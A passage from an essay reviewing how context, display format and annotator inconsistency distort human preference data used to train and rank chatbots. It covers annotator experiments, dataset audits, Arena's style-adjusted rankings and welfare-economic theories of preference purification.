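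Salience may explain this, since tone is obvious at once and a factual error takes effort to find. But the cause may instead be a mistaken belief about the answer's accuracy, which would need a different correction. Suppose B's confident tone makes an annotator think its accuracy is 7 instead of 6. With the considered weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B's utility rises from 6.4 to 7.2, and A's share falls from 55% to 35%. The annotator's weights are already right, so correcting them would add a new error and leave the old one in place. Fact-checking would help this annotator, but not one who knew about B's error and was distracted by B's layout.

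The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one attribute at a time. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question from the one on screen. The crowdworkers rated these answers low for relevance, as they should have, but also for factual accuracy, which the instructions defined independently of the question.

The same study also produced a context effect in the strict sense. One group of annotators rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and another group did the same after going through a checklist of errors. The second group's ratings tracked almost every type of error more closely. The checklist also changed which model came first, from Falcon (an average of 3.79, against 3.76 for MPT) to MPT (3.77, against 3.66 for Falcon). MPT made fewer errors of most types, but not fewer factual errors. These differences are small, but they show how a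 checklist could decide a close comparison between two models. The checklist corrects the ratings if the developer wants the listed errors to count for more than they would without it, and distorts them otherwise.

### Ratings that disagree with comparisons

People often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for a similar conflict in judgments of AI outputs. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared answers in pairs, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs, the researchers converted the ratings into a winner or a tie and checked whether the direct comparison had the same result.

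The results disagreed for 59% of the pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild:

| Result of the two methods | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 41% | 42% |
| One method gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Ties are common with ratings because two answers that both deserve roughly a 6 will get the same score. Pairs where the two methods picked opposite winners are more informative. They make up about a third of the pairs for which both methods gave a winner, compared with the half that random answering would produce.

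Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's choices agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. To isolate the effect of the format, a researcher would need to know how often the same people contradict themselves when they use one format twice.

The direction of any format effect is also unclear. Slovic's work suggests that choosing draws people toward the attribute they consider most important, which for chatbot answers would usually be accuracy. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues report that annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy in pairwise comparisons. But in one of the cases they describe in detail, the people comparing the two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while the people giving ratings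 penalised the dense one.

The researchers showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed. Its 47% tie rate in direct comparisons therefore includes both pairs it rated equal and pairs where the order determined its choice.

The format used for evaluation also affects which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model 39.2%, against 33.9% for answers chosen at random. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model improved on random choice by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation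 could therefore mistake an effect of the shared format for real progress.

A more recent study, *LLMAdBench* (2026), tested a change of display by having annotators compare answers that contained advertising, with and without a label identifying it. The researchers used the same pairs and interface in both conditions and randomized the order of the answers, so they could attribute a difference in preferences to the label. When they split the data into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves agreed closely (a reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it), but both halves could share a distortion. The label also gives annotators information they may want to use, so a change in their choices isn't necessarily a bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for inconsistency in ratings that others had already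 collected.

### Two models of what people compare

Developers can also try to make people's choices better match the preference model used to learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three ways to do this. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid instead of chatbot answers. Each move usually subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Driving into a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the trip. The researchers taught participants these values and therefore knew the correct utilities, which chatbot developers never do.

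Even with known values, a person can compare two paths in more than one way. The partial-return model assumes that people add up the points earned along each path:

P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where R is the sum of the rewards on a path. The regret model assumes that people judge how far each path falls short of the best possible driving:

P(path 1 over path 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

When each move has only one possible result, the regret of a path is V(start) − (R + V(end)), where V is the most the vehicle can still earn from a given position.

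Suppose the vehicle can earn at most 44 points from where it starts. One path goes straight towards the destination. The vehicle loses 3 points along it but can still earn 47 from where it ends, so the path's regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0. The other path makes a detour past three coins. The vehicle gains and loses equal points along it but can earn only 43 from where it ends, so the path's regret is 44 − (0 + 43) = 1. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the detour 95% of the time, because it scores 3 points more along the way. The regret model predicts that they will choose the direct path 73% of the time. A learning algorithm based on the wrong model will get people's values wrong even when they make no mistakes.

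### Showing, training and rewording

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers. This approach isn't practical for real data collection, because a developer who could calculate the numbers would already know the rewards.

In the second experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities. Participants practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, before judging 50 pairs that counted. A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards.

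The third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judgments by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judgments by regret.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on which model the researchers wanted people to follow:

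| Intervention | Target model | Control group | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
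| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Every intervention aimed at partial return had a statistically significant effect. Interventions aimed at regret had a significant effect only when people were shown the regret values or trained in the same game. People in most of the control groups already made choices that fit the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. In the new game, people trained on regret also found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue.

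The researchers tried rewording again in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random location. Because a good decision could now turn out badly, they distinguished regret from a third model, the change in expected return, which also counts luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make choices follow this third model. Agreement with it rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, but by another measure the question made choices fit the regret model significantly better. The question about decision-making, which targeted regret, had no significant effect. A developer would therefore have to test a new question before relying on it.

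The researchers also learned reward functions from the choices and counted how often these produced near-optimal driving. The interventions generally helped. The one clear exception was training people to follow partial return, which made the learned rewards worse in the original game even though the choices fit the assumed model much better. The researchers attribute this at least partly to an identifiability problem, meaning that even unlimited comparisons of that kind would not determine a single set of rewards. When both paths have three moves, adding a point to the reward for every move raises both sums by 3 and leaves the predicted choice unchanged, but it can make driving around forever look better than reaching the destination. Pairs in which one path ends early would reveal the difference, but the dataset had few of them. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the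 results.

The samples were small, partly because the researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded one of 11 people in the regret group but nine of 19 in each of the other two groups, so the people left in each group may have differed in more than their training. The 500 choices in each group came from only ten people, but the significance tests treat the choices as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

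### Revealing a preference or teaching one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. This is plausible in the delivery game, because everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. Better knowledge of the points doesn't seem to explain the results. That knowledge should have made choices fit both models better, but each intervention mainly improved the fit with the model it targeted.

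However, the training came close to telling people what to answer. Those who learned about partial return were later asked "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of which path they preferred. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The corresponding average for regret was 6.3. Many people in the partial-return group were evidently applying a rule they only partly agreed with.

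Such answers are still useful if the algorithm knows which rule people used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different rules. In their example, comparisons based on partial return show only that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons based on regret show only that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

Chatbot answers are harder to handle because no experimenter has assigned their utilities. A developer could train annotators to give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and presentation 0.2, which would return A to its 55% share. But if annotators' own considered weight for accuracy were 0.7, the training would replace their preference with the developer's, and the data would look just as consistent. That is acceptable for a company that openly wants annotators to apply its guidelines, but the company can't then cite the data as evidence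 of what people prefer.

Rewording the question has a weaker version of the same problem. "Which answer would you still prefer after checking the facts?" might draw out a considered judgment, or it might lead people to think they should care about accuracy. Researchers could test this by showing people their answers to the original and reworded questions and asking which they stand by. The agreement survey was a step in this direction, and it suggests that training toward regret mostly reinforced how people already judged the paths, while training toward partial return imposed a new way of judging them.

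### Confidence, discussion and time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has suggested other changes to how developers collect judgments. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, presents them as open questions for researchers.

One proposal is to give confident judgments more weight, either by discounting an annotator's less certain choices or by discounting annotators whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. This would reduce the influence of guesses but would not correct a distortion that leaves people feeling sure. Suppose eye-catching headings have given B 55% of the choices. If the people who chose B are as confident as those who chose A, weighting leaves B's share unchanged, and if they are 20% more confident, B's weighted share rises to 59%. The crowdworkers who trusted authoritative answers may well have been both misled and confident.

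AISI also asks whether annotators should discuss their preferences before rating, and notes that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy. Discussion would be most useful for errors of fact, because an annotator who finds the mistake in B can tell the others instead of being outvoted. But it also changes the context in which annotators choose. In Simonson's experiment, students who expected to defend their choices in class showed a larger attraction effect, so annotators might choose whichever answer is easier to argue for.

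One question in the agenda is whether extra time to reflect would help enough to make up for the smaller amount of data. Another is whether people who judge AI outputs spend little time on both very easy and very hard choices, as the agenda suggests they ideally should. Extra time could also reverse a bias instead of removing it, given the effect of time pressure that Bondi and colleagues found.

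For these questions, AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know. This assumption suits computer code or medical facts. It is less useful for deciding how much a clear layout should count, because more time or discussion may change an annotator's view without showing which view was right.

### AI judges as substitutes

AI judges don't get tired, and a developer can show them the same pair thousands of times. How well they match human judgment depends on the question. The researchers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabelled comparisons that people had already verified, and measured how often each method gave the same label:

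| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

AI alone did worst on subjective questions, where correcting for taste or presentation would matter most. Agreement with human labels is also a limited goal here, because an AI judge that copied every human context effect would score very well.

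AI judges can also have context effects. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a short text, such as a bank customer's question, and gives a probability for each category on a list, in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026). They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They began with the correct category and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of the first two categories' probabilities should stay the same.

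The odds between answers A and B changed with every kind of addition, even an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The researchers measured the shift in log-odds, because log-odds equal the utility gap in a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. After they removed the random variation between identical requests, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52, while the whole gap between A and B is 0.2.

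The direction of the shifts fits the similarity effect. A category that resembled the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability and moved the log-odds by 0.10 in favour of the correct one. Attraction would have moved them the other way. A category that resembled the correct answer had no detectable effect when it came last on the list. But the researchers didn't test a decoy that, like the beer with the lower quality rating, was plainly worse than one of the options. Their result therefore counts against a general tendency for similar options to raise each other's probability, but leaves open whether the classic attraction effect occurs in AI judges.

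Rajput and colleagues also tested a version of the red bus and blue bus problem by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Luce's axiom predicts a fall in the correct answer's probability from 66% to 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong answer's original wording, as a new blue bus should take passengers from a red one.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the influence of the other categories, with shifts below 0.02. But picking the category with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Developers could face a similar trade-off between comparing answers and scoring each one alone, though sorting bank queries is very different from judging long answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, so a third answer can't affect its scores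 directly, but the model can still learn such shifts from an AI judge that saw several answers at once.

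## Analyses of existing preference datasets and chatbot rankings

Experiments on annotators are slow and usually small, but developers and researchers have published hundreds of thousands of human judgments. Some researchers look through these records for people who judged the same thing differently on two occasions. The operators of public chatbot rankings estimate how much a response's length and formatting influence votes, then subtract that influence.

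### Near-identical items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgments in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people, who received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings of the harmfulness of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both contain ratings instead of pairwise comparisons, and PluriHarms contains no AI outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues chose them because the same person had rated several similar items, which is rare in preference data.

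To find similar items, they used a language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs with a similarity score, out of a maximum of 1, of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

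Both counts include differences that people had good reason for. In PRISM, the researchers matched pairs by prompt, but people rated the answers. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the rest, a person may have liked one answer more than the other. An appendix gives a much higher rate for the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. This larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt.

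The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the seven, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first prompt asks about school grades and the second about pupils' personal details more broadly. According to the appendix, 106 pairs of ratings for these four prompt pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. These make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies, although the raters were distinguishing between the prompts correctly.

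### The same request in different words

The other three pairs are a better test of context effects, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
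| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Overall, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The figure rises to 23% without the first pair, for which almost everyone rated both prompts near zero.

For a reward model, the averages matter more. In the app pair, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, a shift that adding more participants would not remove.

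It's less clear that wording caused the shift. The first reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Maximising output sounds more like something an engineer might legitimately want. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two for the final set. The model may therefore have written the two reactor prompts to differ in harm. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

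There is also no baseline for ordinary noise, because people did not rate the same PluriHarms prompt twice. Some might have changed their ratings by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. The researchers ran their own survey with two pairs of prompts and found a statistically significant shift in one pair, but only 15 people took part.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

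PRISM does contain exact repeats. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same answer from the same model ratings that differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
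| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that is not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The categories call for different corrections. In the Bradley–Terry model, a non-attitude corresponds to a choice with β = 0, so a developer can discard it without losing information. A constructed preference is closer to a salience effect, so discarding it would lose information about the considerations behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues use this distinction to answer critics who would use a single, more flexible noise model for all inconsistency.

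However, the sorting depended heavily on the researchers' judgment. They typically called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one rating over another. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges therefore went into that category, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. They present this pattern as support for the categories, but it mostly follows from how they assigned the cases. They also didn't consider that, if other answers were on the screen, the person may have been scoring the greeting relative to them, which would be a context effect.

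The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, and they note that they cannot estimate anything about the rest from these. The figures therefore do not show that 57% of all ratings carry no preference.

Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent comparisons. Suppose an annotator gives answers A and B ratings of 66 and 64 on Monday and 46 and 44 on Friday. Both ratings fell by 20 points, but the annotator would choose A on both days. Consistent ratings can also be misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

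### Removing inconsistent annotators

To test whether inconsistency affects the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and measured the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They then divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

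People with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. The researchers conclude that inconsistency leans towards leniency rather than being random noise. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority harmfulness verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

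Their appendix implies smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, so removing one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6. For the verdicts, they repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The published 18.6% appears to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but a developer who filters annotators would draw only from the consistent half. Removing a random half of the annotators might also have produced some of the 17 changes, because the verdict on a prompt rated close to 50 can easily go either way.

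The ratio may not measure inconsistency at all. It compares people with themselves, which avoids a problem with the 15-point test: someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never fail that test, but would have a ratio close to 1. However, the top of the scale can still make strict people look consistent. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts about child safety at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter annotator sees the same differences but would rate each prompt 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the stricter annotator's ratings are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Their variance is 16, compared with 200 for the lenient annotator, so if both people's ratings vary equally across all prompts, the strict annotator's ratio is less than a tenth of the lenient one's.

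The themes also mix mild and severe prompts, because Li and colleagues designed the dataset to cover the whole range of harm. An annotator who gives a mild prompt 30 and a severe one 100 is following the instructions, but has a higher ratio than one who gives both 100. This could produce the link between consistency and strictness even if every annotator's judgments were stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting annotators improves reward models. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict the ratio, so a developer couldn't use these traits to screen annotators in advance.

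### Choosing between two bad answers

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found a different problem in real comparisons: the preferred reply was often harmful. It audited the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu also used. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then compared two of its replies. Of the roughly 4,200 preferred replies read for the audit, only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed in some way, for example by replying with nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

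These choices may all be sincere and consistent. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only differences in utility, so it can handle a choice between two bad answers. Developers would be wrong to treat the preferred answer as good in itself, as they do if they first train a model to imitate such answers.

### Adjusting rankings for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its operator uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting:

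P(left answer wins) = σ(u(left) − u(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here u is a model's score, and the four z terms measure how much the answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is relative:

z = (left − right) / (left + right),

which the operator then normalises so that the coefficients γ are comparable. Dividing by the sum means that a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

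The regression estimates the scores and the coefficients together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in style, so the data show whether the same model wins more often when its answer is longer than the other model's. The ranking then uses only the scores.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
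| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good model's answer wins 56% of the time. The coefficient on lists is over three times as large when the regression omits length, presumably because long answers contain more lists. A coefficient therefore also includes the effects of any omitted feature that is correlated with it.

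The adjustment had a large effect on some models' ranks, which can include ties:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

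Arena has since changed the formula for some kinds of vote, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In August 2025, it returned the ranking of search tools to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each effect.

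### Distraction or benefit

Removing the advantage of the left-hand answer is uncontroversial, because nobody values an answer for being on the left. Removing the effect of formatting is more debatable, because clear headings may distract the reader from a factual error but may also help them find and understand the answer.

Suppose annotators choose between answers A and B as if accuracy had a weight of 0.7 and presentation 0.3. B then leads by 0.2, and A gets 45% of the choices. B's three-point lead in presentation contributes 0.9 to the gap. A regression that removes this contribution leaves A ahead by 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% share. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the annotators would want on reflection:

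| Considered weight on presentation | Correct share for A | Unadjusted share | Share after removing presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (headings help as much as they seem to) | 45% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.2 (headings get some undue weight) | 55% | 45% | 67% |

In the first case the adjustment creates an error, and in the second it replaces an error of 10 points with one of 12. The adjustment removes all the weight on presentation, whereas a correction for salience should remove only the excess. The votes are the same in both cases, so collecting more would not help distinguish them (the next section gives the formal reason).

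LMSYS acknowledges a related limitation, that length may correlate with unmeasured quality. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomized trials, which could settle that question. An experimenter could show the same text with and without headings and measure how much the headings alone change the vote. To learn whether voters were right to care about headings, the experimenter would also need to test whether headings improve readers' understanding, or ask readers to choose again after checking the facts.

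The advantage for models from the same company is similarly ambiguous. LMArena found that Gemini models did better later in a conversation when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model, and suggested that they may perform better in that setting. If so, the new term removes a real difference in quality.

### What developers would need to disclose

Annotators' instructions can resolve some of this ambiguity. Chehbouni and colleagues report that Anthropic told crowdworkers to consider comprehensiveness for the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF. If longer answers win there, the crowdworkers may just have been following instructions. The same pattern in PRISM, which had no such guidelines, would need another explanation.

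Developers rarely publish enough for this kind of check. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF with survey research and content moderation, using a close reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. They argue that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data reflect the developers' norms. They find that RLHF falls short of survey standards, including in how it defines the population, and that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate the results properly.

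Their analysis concentrates on how developers select and instruct raters. To test for context effects, researchers would also need records of each comparison:

| Record | What researchers could test |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, with dates | Whether a preference for length or formatting followed a request for it |
| The position of each answer, and any other answers shown | Position bias and the effects of a third option |
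| An anonymous annotator code and the order of tasks | Whether earlier answers change later choices |
| Ties and discarded comparisons | Whether filtering removed the close choices that context affects most |
| Repeated comparisons | How often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed |

PRISM links each rating to an anonymous participant profile. LMArena released about 140,000 votes with the order of votes within each session, counts of formatting features, and separate codes for ties and for cases where both answers were bad. Researchers could use the vote order and formatting counts to test whether users who have just seen heavily formatted answers give formatting less weight in the next vote. LMArena picks a new pair of models after each vote, which makes the earlier answers partly random. But it also passes the winning answer on to the next two models, so a change in the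 votes could come from the models' behaviour instead of the users'.

Repeated comparisons are cheap to add. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If some repeats followed a different series of answers than they did the first time, they could also reveal context effects.

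## Theoretical limits on recovering an undistorted preference

Suppose an annotator usually picks answer B over answer A, but picks A after seeing a badly wrong answer. A developer with complete records of every comparison, including the answers the annotator had seen earlier, would know how context changed the choice but not which choice to train on. Welfare economists have the same problem with people whose choices depend on context, and they disagree about what to do.

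### Welfare from consistent choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge what is better for a person using only the person's choices, with no theory of the motives behind them. They describe each choice by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Examples include which option is the default and a number the person has just seen. They then define a relation:

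x P* y if the person never picks y when x is available, under any condition that counts.

The relation P* has no cycles, so any finite set has at least one option that no other option beats. P* also never contradicts a choice the analyst has agreed to count, and any other relation with that property ranks fewer pairs of options.

However, P* often leaves two answers unranked. Suppose context moves the annotator's weight on accuracy between 2/3 and 8/9, as in the salience example. A beats B only when the weight is above 0.75, so P* doesn't rank them. It can still rank B against an answer D that scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for presentation. D has a utility of 7.0 against B's 6.7 at the lowest weight, and 7.7 against 6.2 at the highest, so D is better at every weight in the range and P* ranks it above B. Bernheim and Rangel analyse a similar case, in which an arbitrary number changes how much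 a person values one of two goods. As the range of weights narrows, their criterion approaches the standard one with a single utility function.

Random noise is a bigger obstacle for reward modelling. An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes picks the worse answer, so a rule that ranks A above B only if annotators never choose B over A would leave almost every pair unranked. A developer could instead require A to win more than half the time in every context.

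Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. B's headings would stay the same, so by this test they belong to the option, while the remembered bad answer belongs to the annotator's situation. The framework would therefore treat a steady attraction to headings as a preference, even if the annotator would reject it on reflection.

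The analyst can exclude choices made under confusion or manipulation. Excluding every choice made before the annotator checked the facts would probably help A. But the analyst cannot justify the exclusion from the choices alone, and so must again judge what counts as an error.

### Preferences freed from error

Many behavioural economists accept that judgment and treat context-dependent choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this preference purification, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's version, the purified preference is what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that the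 annotator would choose "on reflection" are a purified preference.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent supposedly has consistent preferences that the shell distorts, but nobody explains how its mind works. They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median price of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the two valuations together look irrational, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

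In another of their examples, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger drew their attention to filling food, much as headings may draw an annotator's attention to presentation. It is hard to find faulty reasoning here that a correction could undo.

Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the ranking by price does not depend on the customer's perceptions. When people compare chatbot answers, preferring broken code because it looks tidy is a similar mistake, whereas preferring headings to plain paragraphs is more like valuing the mug. A developer therefore has firmer grounds for correcting comparisons in which raters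 missed factual errors than for correcting the weight raters give to presentation.

Hausman defends purification as a way to measure welfare, but has reservations about using it to steer people's choices. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to Hausman's comments on their paper, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The econ within or the econ above* offers another defence of purification. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences are consistent with each other. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, the theory doesn't need an inner agent to do the reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency doesn't determine the weights. An annotator who gave accuracy a weight of 2/3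 in every context would be as consistent as one who always gave it 0.8.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the dispute to a conflict between two principles. Normative context-independence means that what is good for a person does not change with the context, and consumer sovereignty means deferring to the person's own choices. If those choices change with context and each choice is fully authoritative, what is good for the person changes too, so an economist has to compromise on one of the principles.

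### Preferences formed during the task

Purification is harder still if the annotator had no preference before the task began. Slovic argued that people often construct preferences while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues classified inconsistent repeat ratings and attributed about a third of them to constructed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this process in which people first evaluate each option by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weigh the standards against each other as far as they can, and finally decide. The weighing can depend on context, and sometimes it produces no ranking.

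In this model, an annotator could have a stable view that A is more accurate and B is better presented, but no settled view of how much accuracy matters relative to presentation. No correction could then recover the annotator's true weight on accuracy, because the annotator doesn't have one. The developer could still collect separate evaluations of accuracy and presentation and choose the weights openly.

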